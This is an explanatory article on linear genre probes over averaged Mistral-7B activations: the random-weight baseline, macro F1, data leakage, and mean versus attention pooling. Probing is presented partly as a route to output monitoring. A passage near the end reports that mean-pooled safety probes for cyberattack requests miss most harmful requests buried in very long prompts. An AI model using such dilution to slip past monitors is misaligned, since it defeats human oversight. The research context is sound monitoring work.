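# Linear probes for text genre on averaged activations, and the random-network baseline

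## What a genre probe is and what question it answers

A genre probe is a small classifier that predicts what kind of text a passage is (such as a news report, a story, instructions or code) from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Its only input is a summary of those numbers, usually their average over the whole passage. The probe is linear, which means it can only weight its inputs, add them up and compare the totals. Researchers train such probes to find out what information a model holds about a text as a whole, and in what form.

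*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) reports a genre-probe score of 0.98 out of 1 on one collection of texts with Mistral-7B, and 0.71 on another. Such scores are hard to interpret because genre affects the wording throughout a passage, and almost any numerical summary of the text will preserve some of that information.

Researchers are interested in whole passages partly because most research on the internals of language models explains single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods for tracing a computation through a network find the parts responsible for one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to summarise. Anyone overseeing a model also cares about longer stretches of output,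 and Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues present genre as a step towards monitoring at that scale. The step is an early one, because their probes name the genre of a text the model has just received, which a person could also find out by reading it. The researchers leave forecasts of what the model will write next to future work. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, lists several groups that were already probing representations of whole sentences between 2016 and 2018.

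### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. In small models the list is hundreds of numbers long, in large ones it can run to tens of thousands. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the fact that "river" came earlier in the sentence. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to what is already there:

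vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the residual stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. The identity of the word is therefore still one term in the sum even near the top of the network, and a probe there can draw on either that or what the network has computed about the word's context.

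A hidden state, or activation, is the network's vector for one token at one layer. A 200-token passage in a 32-layer network has 6,400 of them, far too many to give a simple classifier directly.

### The recipe

The experimenter begins with passages that already carry genre labels and runs each one through a frozen model, that is, one whose weights stay fixed throughout. At a chosen layer, the experimenter averages the hidden states h of all n tokens into one vector x:

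x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

This is mean pooling. It gives every passage a vector of the same length, whether the passage is a headline or a chapter.

For each genre k, the linear probe has a list of weights wₖ and an offset bₖ. It computes wₖ · x + bₖ (multiply each number in x by its weight, add up the products, add the offset) and predicts the genre with the highest total. Training adjusts only these weights and offsets. The probe is trained on part of the passages (80% in the work of Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues) and scored on the rest, because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training examples without learning a pattern that holds for new ones. Repeating this at each layer shows where in the network genre is easiest to read.

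Researchers keep the classifier simple because a more powerful one might learn to identify the genre by itself from raw clues, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the network. Linear probes reduce this risk but do not remove it, so researchers also run control tasks with randomly assigned labels.

Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the labelled texts that train and test it, the model under study, and the data that trained that model. A score of 0.98 therefore depends on all four, and it can drop to 0.71 when only the labelled texts change.

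### Genre and register

The labels come from linguistics, where "genre" and "register" are used for much the same thing. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use. They describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features common in it, and the reasons those features suit the situation. Face-to-face conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are talking to each other about their own affairs. News reports have few of these because the reporter addresses nobody in particular and normally leaves out personal feelings. Both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and Biber and Conrad stress that very few registers have words or constructions found nowhere else.

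They reserve "genre" for the conventions that shape a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre marker may therefore occur only once. Two paragraphs from the middle of a letter are enough to study its register, but they may contain nothing that marks it as a letter. So an averaged vector should suit registers better than genres, since a feature that recurs throughout a passage contributes to the average each time, while a single "Dear Sir" is a few tokens among hundreds. But if registers differ in how often ordinary words occur, someone counting pronouns by hand can also tell many of them apart.

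"Genre" and "register" overlap because they are, as Lee (2001) puts it in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, "two different points of view covering the same ground". In Lee's usage, "register" refers to a text viewed as language, and "genre" to a text viewed as a member of a category that a culture recognises. Wills and affidavits, for example, are genres written in the legal register. Often, though, the same label names both a register and a genre. "Conversation" can mean a way of talking or a class of spoken texts, and weather reports are a register by their language and a genre by their place in the newspaper. Specialists also have trouble keeping the terms apart. Lee points to a linguist who gave recipes as an example of each, and to Biber's switch from "genre" in earlier studies to "register" in later ones.

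Computational work mostly ignores the distinction between register and genre. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which attaches such labels to web text on a very large scale, uses the phrase "register (or genre)". Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues use "genre" throughout, although their second collection is the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a set of web texts that human annotators sorted by register.

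"Genre" can also mean a bookshop category, which is closer to topic, and confusing this sense with register is a more serious mistake. Myntti, Repo and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting Register and Genre*, trained one classifier on register labels such as Interactive Discussion and another on Kindle categories such as Politics & Social Sciences, then applied both to a million web documents. The two sets of labels were nearly independent. Knowing a document's register reduced the uncertainty about its Kindle category only from 2.23 bits to 2.07. People discuss both engines and elections in the same sort of forum, for example. If most of the discussions in its training texts concern one subject, a probe that seems to recognise discussions could be recognising the subject.

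### Accuracy, macro F1 and weak yardsticks

Accuracy is the share of held-out passages that the classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when some genres are much more common than others. If 90 of 100 passages are news reports and 10 are instructions, a classifier that always answers "news" has an accuracy of 0.90 but identifies none of the instructions.

The F1 score for a genre is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either of them is low. Precision is the share of passages given that genre's label that belong to the genre. Recall is the share of passages in the genre that the classifier labels correctly. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the genres, so rare genres count as much as common ones.

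Now compare the program with a probe that finds 8 of the 10 instructions but also mistakes 10 news reports for instructions.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 for news | F1 for instructions | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "news" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

By accuracy the probe is slightly worse than a program that ignores its input. Macro F1 puts them in the right order.

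The same effect occurs in real corpora. Myntti and colleagues' register classifier, which is a retrained language model rather than a probe, has an F1 of 0.74 pooled over all its decisions. Its F1 is 0.89 for song lyrics and poems but zero for editorials, of which the test set had 19. Averaging the F1 scores for its 24 labels equally gives about 0.67, but the failure on editorials is still visible only in the per-class scores.

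The usual baseline is chance, or the score from always naming the largest class. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used 23,323 CORE texts in eight categories, which ranged in size from 214 instructional texts to 6,992 news reports. Always answering "news report" gives an accuracy of 30% and a macro F1 of about 0.06. Guessing uniformly at random among the eight categories gives 12.5% and about 0.10. A score of 0.71 looks very high compared with either baseline.

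Neither of those strategies uses the text. Beating them proves only that the probe's input has some connection with genre. The number of curly brackets and semicolons in a text has such a connection too, and a simple rule can use it to label text as code without a language model. Belinkov asks what one should make of a probe that scores 87.8, and the answer depends on what the score is compared with. Some researchers compare it with the score from simpler representations, such as fixed word vectors that ignore context. Others set an upper bound, such as human performance or the score of a separate model trained from scratch on the same labels. Others run the probe on a randomised version of the network, and Belinkov reports that even these random features carry a significant amount of information a probe can decode.

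### Three claims a high score might support

The most modest claim is that genre can be predicted from the text. A high score on held-out passages establishes this, at least for texts like the ones in the test. A frozen network receives only the text, so any clue the probe finds in the hidden states must have come from there. This also means the claim isn't specific to language models, and a classifier using word counts could establish it with far less compute.

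A more interesting claim is that training made the genre easier to read from the activations. The hidden states cannot contain more information about a passage's genre than the passage itself does, but training can gather clues scattered over many words and their interactions into a form that a weighted sum picks up. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes between information being present in a representation and a linear classifier being able to decode it. Supporting the claim requires comparing the probe's score with that of the same probe on the same passages with an untrained network, and with that of a good classifier that works from the text alone. Belinkov similarly concludes that absolute statements about the quality of a representation are difficult to defend, but that better controls have made it feasible to make relative statements about how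 extractable a property is.

A high probe score is poor evidence that the model uses genre when it predicts the next token. The claim is plausible, since knowing that a text is a recipe would help the model predict what comes next. But the experimenter trains the probe separately, after the model is trained, and the model's own computation doesn't pass through it. To show that the model uses genre, one has to alter the hidden states and see whether the output changes accordingly. Belinkov describes experiments of this kind on grammatical properties, with mixed results. In one, adjusting the hidden states with the help of a probe improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes had decoded well did not necessarily do much harm to the model's predictions. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) treats probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability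 and makes no causal claims from it. Barez and colleagues go further and define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. By that definition, the direction a genre probe finds is only a candidate feature until an intervention shows that it has such an effect.

A low score would not rule out that the model uses genre either. The model might use it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect or that is lost when activations are averaged over the passage.

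## The Mistral-7B genre experiment, from text to score

In November 2025, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues published an experiment in which they probed Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, and ran the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The work grew out of a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, which aimed to forecast where a model's output was heading. In the project plan's example, a model that has just listed a recipe's ingredients will most likely go on to the instructions rather than a story or a review. A monitor that could read such a sequence of themes from the activations might flag unwanted output before the model writes it. The team first needed labelled passages and some evidence that hidden states reveal the labels.

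### Texts the model wrote

Mistral itself wrote the text in the first of the two collections. The researchers wrote 68 open-ended prompts meant to draw out five kinds of text: instructions, speech, narrative, explanation and code. They gave this list to Mistral-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow requests, asked it for more prompts of the same sort, and threw out the ones that were gibberish or off-topic. That brought the total to 669. Mistral then answered each prompt in at most 500 tokens.

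A single answer often mixes genres. When asked for a C++ class representing a geometric shape, Mistral wrote an introductory sentence, then the program, then a paragraph explaining how it works. So the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to split each answer into sections and label each one as instructional, narrative, explanatory, speech, code or "other". People reviewed the labels and removed the sections that GPT-4 got wrong.

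One published example is a tale about an inventor named Archimedes who builds a machine that can see the future. GPT-4 split it into seven pieces. It labelled the title "other", along with the last few words, where Mistral had stopped mid-sentence. It labelled four of the remaining pieces "narrative" and the fifth, in which Archimedes starts building the machine and the text dwells on its gears and pulleys, "explanatory". A reader could easily disagree with that last label, since the paragraph also carries the story forward.

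| Genre | Chunks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional | 1,159 | 36% |
| Explanatory | 699 | 22% |
| Speech | 548 | 17% |
| Narrative | 542 | 17% |
| Code | 290 | 9% |

Always answering "instructional" on this collection gives a macro F1 of about 0.11, and guessing uniformly among the five genres gives about 0.19.

The counts add up to 3,238 chunks, although the paper elsewhere reports 3,914. The missing 676 may be the pieces labelled "other", such as titles and broken-off endings. If so, the experiment left them out, and the score applies only to passages that fit one of the five genres.

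Several steps in this procedure make the genres easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary text. GPT-4 chose the boundaries and the labels together, so a code chunk starts and ends where the code does. A monitor running while a model writes would not have these boundaries. (The team later tried to find them automatically by starting a new chunk wherever the similarity between token activations fell below a threshold. They judged that this worked reasonably well but left room for improvement.) The reviewers also removed mislabelled chunks instead of relabelling them, which probably removed many borderline cases.

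The definitions of the five genres would otherwise leave many borderline cases. The researchers define narrative as a "spoken or written account of connected events" and speech as "spoken words", so a character who tells a story aloud satisfies both. The request to GPT-4 contained only the category names, so GPT-4 had to apply its own understanding of them. A probe that scores 0.98 is therefore very good at reproducing GPT-4's judgements after people have filtered them. GPT-4 saw only the text, so the labels don't depend on anything that happened inside Mistral.

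The prompts also tie genre to subject. One asked for a children's fable and another for an explanation of quicksort, a sorting algorithm. If most narratives are about inventors and talking animals while most explanations are about computing, a probe can score well by detecting subject instead of genre.

### Texts from the web

The second collection is a modified version of CORE. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged its registers into eight categories and gave each text a single label. A page that tells a story while reviewing a product can therefore have only one of those labels, and a probe that predicts the other is marked wrong even though its answer is defensible.

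The categories are also very uneven in size, with almost 33 news reports for every instructional text. In the generated collection, the largest class is only four times the size of the smallest. Many different people wrote these pages for their own reasons, without a prompt designed to produce a clear example of a genre. Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2022), in *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web*, reached a best F1 of 0.68 on CORE's own labels, using a retrained language model that reads the text directly.

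### From hidden states to predictions

The researchers recorded the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream at each layer, and averaged each of the three over all the tokens in the passage. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so this gives 96 averaged vectors per passage, each with 4,096 numbers.

The three kinds of activation can give different results. A probe on the attention output gets only what one layer's attention adds, while a probe on the residual stream can succeed even at a layer that does nothing relevant to genre, because the residual stream still contains what earlier layers added.

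Next came standardisation. For each of the 4,096 positions in the vector, one subtracts the average value across passages and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Some dimensions of a hidden state take much larger values than others, and without this step they would dominate any classifier that measures distances or penalises large weights.

In the generated collection, 80% of the chunks are used for training. That is about 2,590 chunks, fewer than the 4,096 numbers that describe each one. A linear classifier can usually fit that few examples perfectly whatever their labels are, so only the score on the test chunks is informative.

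That makes the independence of the test chunks important, but Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report keeping all the chunks of a text on the same side of the split. If each prompt produced one text, the 3,914 chunks come from 669 texts, or nearly six chunks per text. If the split assigns each chunk separately and one of the four narrative chunks about Archimedes lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is over 99%. The probe may then have learned that passages about Archimedes and his machine are narrative, and it would classify the test chunk correctly without having learned anything general about stories.

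This shortcut would sometimes make the probe misclassify a chunk. The "explanatory" paragraph about the gears comes from the same tale, so a probe relying on the inventor's name would label it narrative. But wherever most chunks from a text have the same label, the overlap raises the score. It could also raise the random network's score, because names and repeated phrases affect that network's activations too. Keeping all chunks from a text on the same side of the train/test split would remove most of the problem. Some would remain, because Mistral wrote most of the prompts in imitation of the first 68, and similar prompts can produce similar stories.

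### Which of the probes are linear

The researchers describe their probes as shallow classifiers from scikit-learn, a standard Python machine-learning library. They ran them with Lazy Predict, a tool that fits many such classifiers to the same data without tuning them. Shallow classifiers are not necessarily linear, and the example in the tool's documentation lists 30 classifiers of very different types.

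| How the classifier decides | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of the inputs (linear) | logistic regression, linear support vector machine, perceptron, ridge classifier, linear discriminant analysis |
| Curved or stepwise boundaries | nearest neighbours, decision trees, random forests, support vector machine with its default kernel, quadratic discriminant analysis |
| Ignores the inputs | dummy classifier |

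A score from the first row shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector can identify genre. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the vector. Its success shows that the vector contains information about genre, but perhaps in a form that no weighted sum could read. The 0.98 score therefore supports a claim about linear readability only if a linear classifier reached it or came close.

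The effect of overlap between training and test chunks also depends on the type of classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test chunk the most common label among its nearest training chunks, which may well come from the same text as the test chunk.

Pandala's *Supervised Models*, the source code behind the tool, computes the standardisation from the training passages alone, which is correct. The F1 score it prints is weighted, so each class counts in proportion to its size. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report macro F1, so they had to supply that measure themselves or calculate it from the predictions.

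The choice between macro and weighted F1 matters on CORE. A probe with an F1 of 0.30 on instructional texts and 0.77 on each of the other seven categories would have a macro F1 of 0.71 but a weighted F1 of almost 0.77, because instructional texts make up less than 1% of the collection and their low score barely affects the weighted average.

The program also ranks the classifiers by test-set score, so anyone who quotes the top one has used the test set to choose it. The abstract gives the scores as "up to" 98% and 71%, which suggests they are maxima. With 96 vectors per passage and about 25 usable classifiers, each collection could have about 2,400 results to choose from.

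Choosing the best result inflates the score, though probably not by much. The generated collection has about 650 test chunks, so an accuracy near 0.98 has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point, and picking the highest of many similar results might add a point or so. On CORE, the noise comes mainly from the smallest class, which has about 43 test texts but counts for an eighth of the macro F1. Chance variation in that class alone can move the overall score by about 0.01.

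None of this could raise a probe's score from 0.19 to 0.98, but it could matter for the comparison with the random network, where the difference may be much smaller. Choosing the best result for both networks would cancel part of the effect. The lack of tuning could also skew the comparison, because the tool's default settings may suit one network's activations better than the other's.

### The scores and how they change with depth

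The best macro F1 is 0.98 on the generated collection and 0.71 on CORE. The collections differ in who wrote the texts, the number of categories, class balance and who assigned the labels, so the experiment cannot show which difference accounts for the drop. Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the texts in the first collection and, according to the team, was also the network under study. A model's stories tend to open with the same few phrases, and its code tends to come after the same sort of introduction. This uniformity would help any classifier, including one trained on random activations.

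Scores rise with depth in the trained network. Before the first layer, the average over a passage is only a compressed record of its word counts, so better scores at later layers mean that the network's processing has made something about genre easier to read. This is some evidence for learned structure, but how strong it is depends on the random network. The random network's layers also mix information between tokens, so if its scores rise in the same way, mixing alone might explain the improvement.

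A rise in accuracy in one model may not hold for other models or other kinds of label. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 linear probes on residual-stream activations from four instruction-tuned models to predict which of 16 task categories a prompt belonged to. In all four models, some categories, such as spatial navigation, became readable at earlier layers than others. The late layers differed between models, and in Mistral-7B accuracy fell there. The study had only 215 prompts, about 13 per category, and its categories are tasks, not genres, so it doesn't contradict the genre result. But it is a reason to be careful about the exact shape of a curve, especially since the finer ordering of the categories changed with how the features were scaled.

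The trained network scores higher than the random one on both collections. The random network still beats chance because its activations depend on which words the passage contains. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues show the random network's scores only as curves. They call the comparison between the two networks a control task, a term other researchers reserve for tests with randomly assigned labels.

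### Two readings of the same gap

In the paper, the researchers treat the trained network's consistent lead as evidence that their probes pick up genuine representations of genre. They are much less confident in an informal write-up on the forum LessWrong, where they describe the gap between the two networks as "surprisingly small" and conclude that the probes seem to rely more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features of the text.

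The post isn't entirely consistent, since it also says that the probes on the random network did "much worse", but it gives no scores for that network. It also swaps the two main scores, giving 98% for CORE and 71% for the generated texts. The paper reports the reverse, which is far more plausible because classifiers that read the text directly have struggled with CORE. The post also names "list" as a genre where the paper has "instructional". The post is useful for seeing how the team interpreted its results, but the paper is the better source for the numbers.

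The paper and the post can agree on the facts, because a lead can be both consistent and small. They differ over what it implies, and each claims more than the comparison can support. A consistent lead shows that training changed the activations in a way that helps the probe, but the change need not involve genre as such. For example, training gives words with related meanings similar vectors, so a probe trained on stories containing "wizard" may be better at classifying a test story containing "sorcerer", which would raise the score through vocabulary alone.

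A small gap also doesn't show that the probe on the trained network depends on spurious cues. Two probes can reach similar scores using different information, such as word frequencies in one case and something the model has computed about the passage in the other. The gap is also necessarily small when both scores are high. If the probe on the random network scored 0.90 on the generated texts (an invented figure), the probe on the trained network would lead by only 0.08 but make about a fifth as many errors.

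"Spurious" may be the wrong word for some of these cues. On Biber and Conrad's definition, frequent "I" and "you" are part of what makes a text conversational, so a probe that relies on them has found a real property of the register, though not one that requires a language model to find. The name Archimedes, however, goes with narrative only by an accident of the prompts. The gap between the two networks cannot separate these cases, since either kind of cue can help both probes.

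The team has since moved away from this approach, which the post says is probably not the best way to reach the team's goals. Its attempts at actual forecasting went badly. In one, the team trained various predictors on the activations from the first 100 tokens of a text to predict either the activation at token 120 or a summary of the activations over tokens 100 to 120, but the predictions barely changed from one input to another.

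In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues had more success with a single position. They copied the activations at the double line break between two paragraphs from one run of a model into another, and found that this carried over significant information about the next paragraph. They did not test genre labels, but if a model concentrates such information at a few tokens, averaging over the whole passage gives those tokens very little weight.

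## What averaging keeps and loses

Mean pooling gives each of the n tokens in a passage a weight of 1/n, whether the token is a line break or the most telling word in the text. For one genre, a linear probe with weights w and offset b gives the averaged vector x the score w · x + b. Writing x out in full gives

w · x + b = w · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)] / n

So the probe's score for the averaged activation equals the average of the scores it would give each token separately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe, which detects requests for help with cyberattacks, as an average of token scores. Researchers can also use this equality to trace a passage's score back to its words. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses token scores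 to draw heat maps over the text. A heat map for a genre probe could show whether a "narrative" label comes from past-tense verbs or from the name Archimedes.

The equality holds only for linear classifiers. A random forest's score for an averaged activation can't be broken down into scores for the individual tokens. Even with a linear classifier, the best weights for separating averages will usually differ from the best weights for separating single tokens, because single tokens vary far more.

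### Word frequencies before the first layer

Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which word it is (treating tokens as whole words for simplicity). If word v has the vector eᵥ and occurs cᵥ times in the passage, then

x = Σ (cᵥ/n) eᵥ and w · x + b = Σ (cᵥ/n)(w · eᵥ) + b

where the sums run over the vocabulary. Each word has a fixed score, w · eᵥ, and the passage's score is the sum of these, weighted by how frequent each word is. That is a bag-of-words classifier. Word order appears nowhere in the formula.

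Suppose a vocabulary has four words, each with a two-dimensional vector, and a probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The probe labels a text "recipe" when its score is positive and "story" when it is negative.

| Word | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| stir | (4, 0) | 4 |
| wait | (2, 0) | 2 |
| then | (2, 2) | 0 |
| they | (0, 4) | −4 |

The recipe is "Stir, wait, then stir." Its four vectors add up to (12, 2), so the average is (3, 0.5) and the score is 2.5. The story is "They wait, then they stir." Its five vectors add up to (8, 10), so the average is (1.6, 2) and the score is −0.4. Averaging the word scores gives the same results: (4 + 2 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.5 for the recipe and (−4 + 2 + 0 − 4 + 4)/5 = −0.4 for the story.

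Swapping the verbs in the story gives "They stir, then they wait." The events happen in the opposite order, but the average is still (1.6, 2) and the score is still −0.4.

The two numbers in w fix all four word scores, whereas an ordinary bag-of-words classifier could choose each score independently. The vector for "stir" is twice the vector for "wait", so "stir" always scores twice as much, and no choice of w can count "stir" towards recipes and "wait" towards stories. In Mistral-7B, 4,096 weights per genre determine the scores of 32,000 tokens. At this level the probe can never fit its training texts better than an unrestricted linear classifier on word frequencies, although the restriction may help it on new texts if similar words have similar vectors. The probe still has a lot of freedom, even when the word vectors are random.

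At this stage, GPT-2 also adds a vector for each token's position to its word vector, as D'Souza (2026) explains in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* The average over a passage of n tokens then includes the mean of the first n position vectors, which depends only on n. Reordering the words still doesn't change the average, but the length of the passage now affects it. Mistral-7B handles position inside its attention layers and adds no such vector.

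### What the layers add

Attention in these models looks only backwards, so after the first layer a token's state can contain information about the tokens before it. In "They wait, then they stir", the state at "stir" can reflect the earlier "wait". In the swapped version it can't, because "wait" comes later. The two averages will now usually differ. For the residual stream,

average state = average word vector + average of everything the layers have added

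The average of the word vectors depends only on how often each word occurs, as in a bag of words. The layers can add information about context, such as whether "stir" is a command or has "they" as its subject. A probe on the averaged activations can then respond to how often verbs are commands, which word counts alone do not show. Averaging still discards the order of the states, so word order can affect the result only if the layers have already recorded it in individual states.

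A token can influence only its own state and later ones, so the first token can affect all n states and the last just one. This could keep an early genre marker such as "Dear Sir" detectable after averaging. If the network marks every later token as part of a letter, the average retains that mark at nearly full strength.

There is some evidence that networks build up whole-text properties in this way. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained small language models on synthetic stories and probed them for each story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature (such as a twist ending). In the two largest models, accuracy was about 30% lower near the first layers. These probes used a learned weighting of the tokens instead of a plain average, so the result is better evidence about what the layers compute than about mean pooling.

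### Spread-out evidence and single clues

Averaging works well when many tokens each provide a little evidence. Suppose token scores average 0.2 standard deviations higher in recipes than in stories. A classifier that uses one token, with a threshold halfway between the two means, is right 54% of the time. The average of 400 independent tokens has a standard deviation a twentieth as large, so the same threshold is right about 98% of the time. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

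Genre seems to fit this description. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) tested a pooling rule that learns a weight for each position in the text. On Mistral-7B, the weights were nearly uniform for text classification but concentrated on the last token for next-token prediction.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, including narrative and academic tone, in three models. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance. Plain averaging reached 0.77 across the three models. A rule that gives frequent words less weight, designed for comparing sentence meanings, reached only 0.61. This makes sense if much of the evidence lies in the proportions of common words, as Biber and Conrad's account of registers suggests.

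Agarwal's scores were near the maximum for narrative, academic tone and code documentation, and no better than chance for hedging and causation. The gap may reflect how widely the evidence is spread through each passage, but it could also come from the choice of texts. The narrative passages came from a creative-writing collection and the non-narrative ones from Wikipedia, so a probe could separate them by subject or source. For hedging, Agarwal compared each passage with a copy that had the hedges removed, which leaves far fewer clues.

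Averaging dilutes the effect of a single high-scoring token, especially in a long text. If the token's score is 50 points above the rest, it raises the average by 5 points in a 10-token text but by only 0.1 in a 500-token one. Kramár and colleagues measured an extreme case by hiding harmful requests in prompts full of program code, some close to a million tokens long. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of the long ones. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt has only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average.

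The same insensitivity would be correct for a genre probe, because a genre label describes most of a passage and such a prompt is almost entirely code. A harmful request, however, is harmful regardless of how much text surrounds it.

Passages that mix genres are harder to classify. The average over a web page is the average of its parts weighted by their lengths, and a linear probe's scores combine in the same way. Suppose the first half of a page scores 5 for personal blog, 4 for opinion and 0 for persuasion, while the second half scores 0, 4 and 5. The whole page then scores 4 for opinion and 2.5 for each of the others, so opinion ranks first even though it did not rank first in either half.

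### Start tokens, padding and length

Many models use a special start token before the text. Nothing precedes this token, so its state is the same for every passage and holds no information about genre. As expected, Agarwal's probes on the first token alone scored 0.50.

The start token can distort an average. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that many models produce a few enormous values at start tokens and punctuation, in the same few dimensions and nearly constant from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. Averaging over n tokens turns this value into 2,600/n, which is 130 for a 20-token passage and 13 for a 200-token one. That dimension of the average is then almost a measure of passage length, which a probe can use wherever genres differ in length. Standardising the features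 doesn't help, because it only rescales the signal. A network with random weights has not learned to produce such values, so they could also widen the gap in probe accuracy between a trained and a random network for reasons unrelated to genre.

The model depends on these values. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its predictions collapsed. The remedy is to keep the start token in the input but exclude it from the average. In Mistral-7B, removing it from the input as well can cause huge values to appear in the text, where the average would include them. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that without a start token the huge value appears at the first full stop, and that adding a start token moves it away from the full stop. Sun and colleagues, who ran their main tests without a start token, also list Mistral-7B among the models where words like "and"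 and "of" can carry such values.

Software that processes several passages at once pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. The average has to skip this padding, or a short passage's vector will consist mostly of it. Line breaks and indentation are real tokens, and code contains many of them. Including them in the average lets the probe use layout, and even if they are excluded, later tokens may still carry information about them. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues do not state how they handled start tokens, padding or whitespace, all of which can affect a score.

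Length also matters because short passages give noisier averages. If tokens were independent, the average of 20 would have five times the standard deviation of the average of 500. Agarwal limited most passages to 300–500 tokens and kept each rewritten passage within 25 tokens of its original so that a probe could not use length to predict the label.

Standardising causes the least trouble of these steps because it gives the same result before or after averaging, as long as the means and standard deviations are the same. A linear probe's score on a standardised average is therefore still the average of its scores on the standardised tokens.

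### Other ways to pool

Last-token pooling uses only hₙ, the one state that can include information from the whole passage. But the network computes hₙ to predict the next token, so hₙ may contain little about the text as a whole.

Maximum pooling takes the largest value in each dimension or, in another version, the highest token score. In the toy example, "stir" has the highest score in both texts, 4, so the highest token score cannot separate them. Maximum pooling is better suited to labels that one word can determine. D'Souza found it slightly better than averaging for detecting stereotypes in short sentences, where replacing a single word often changes the label.

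Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token:

x = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, where aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / [exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ)]

An attention probe weights tokens using a vector q, which is trained along with the rest of the probe. If q is zero, all n tokens get equal weight and the result is mean pooling, while a very large q can put nearly all the weight on one token. EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. Probes with eight of these vectors mostly beat mean pooling, but probes with one had mixed results. Mean pooling beat last-token pooling on one group of datasets and lost to it on another.

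On Mistral-7B, plain averaging does well:

| Test | Mean | Last token | Maximum | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, 17 concepts (AUROC) | 0.768 | 0.751 | 0.739 | – |
| Ennadir and colleagues, banking queries (accuracy) | 88.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 73.4% |
| Ennadir and colleagues, tweets (accuracy) | 67.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% | 46.6% |

The best pooling rule depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which covers company sustainability topics, last-token pooling was best for environmental content and maximum pooling was best for social and governance content. The pooling rule can also matter less than the method used to find the probe's direction. In Agarwal's tests, the gap between the best and worst of these methods was about nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and last-token pooling.

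Long inputs are hard for attention pooling too. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks. Each ordinary token gets only a tiny weight, but hundreds of thousands of them together can outweigh the request. Training on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. A probe that computed attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and took the highest needed less compute, and missed 3% after training on short prompts alone. Taking a maximum can cause more false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance for one. One variant caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe.

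Plain averaging did poorly on the story properties that Finke and colleagues probed, which are probably the labels closest to genre in these experiments. Attention pooling often concentrated on a single token. The best rule by far was a weighted average in which each token's weight is a learned linear function of its state. Finke and colleagues learned those weights from about 250,000 stories. The Mistral-generated genre collection has about a hundredth as many training examples, so it helps that mean pooling has no weights to learn.

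## Why a network with random weights still separates genres

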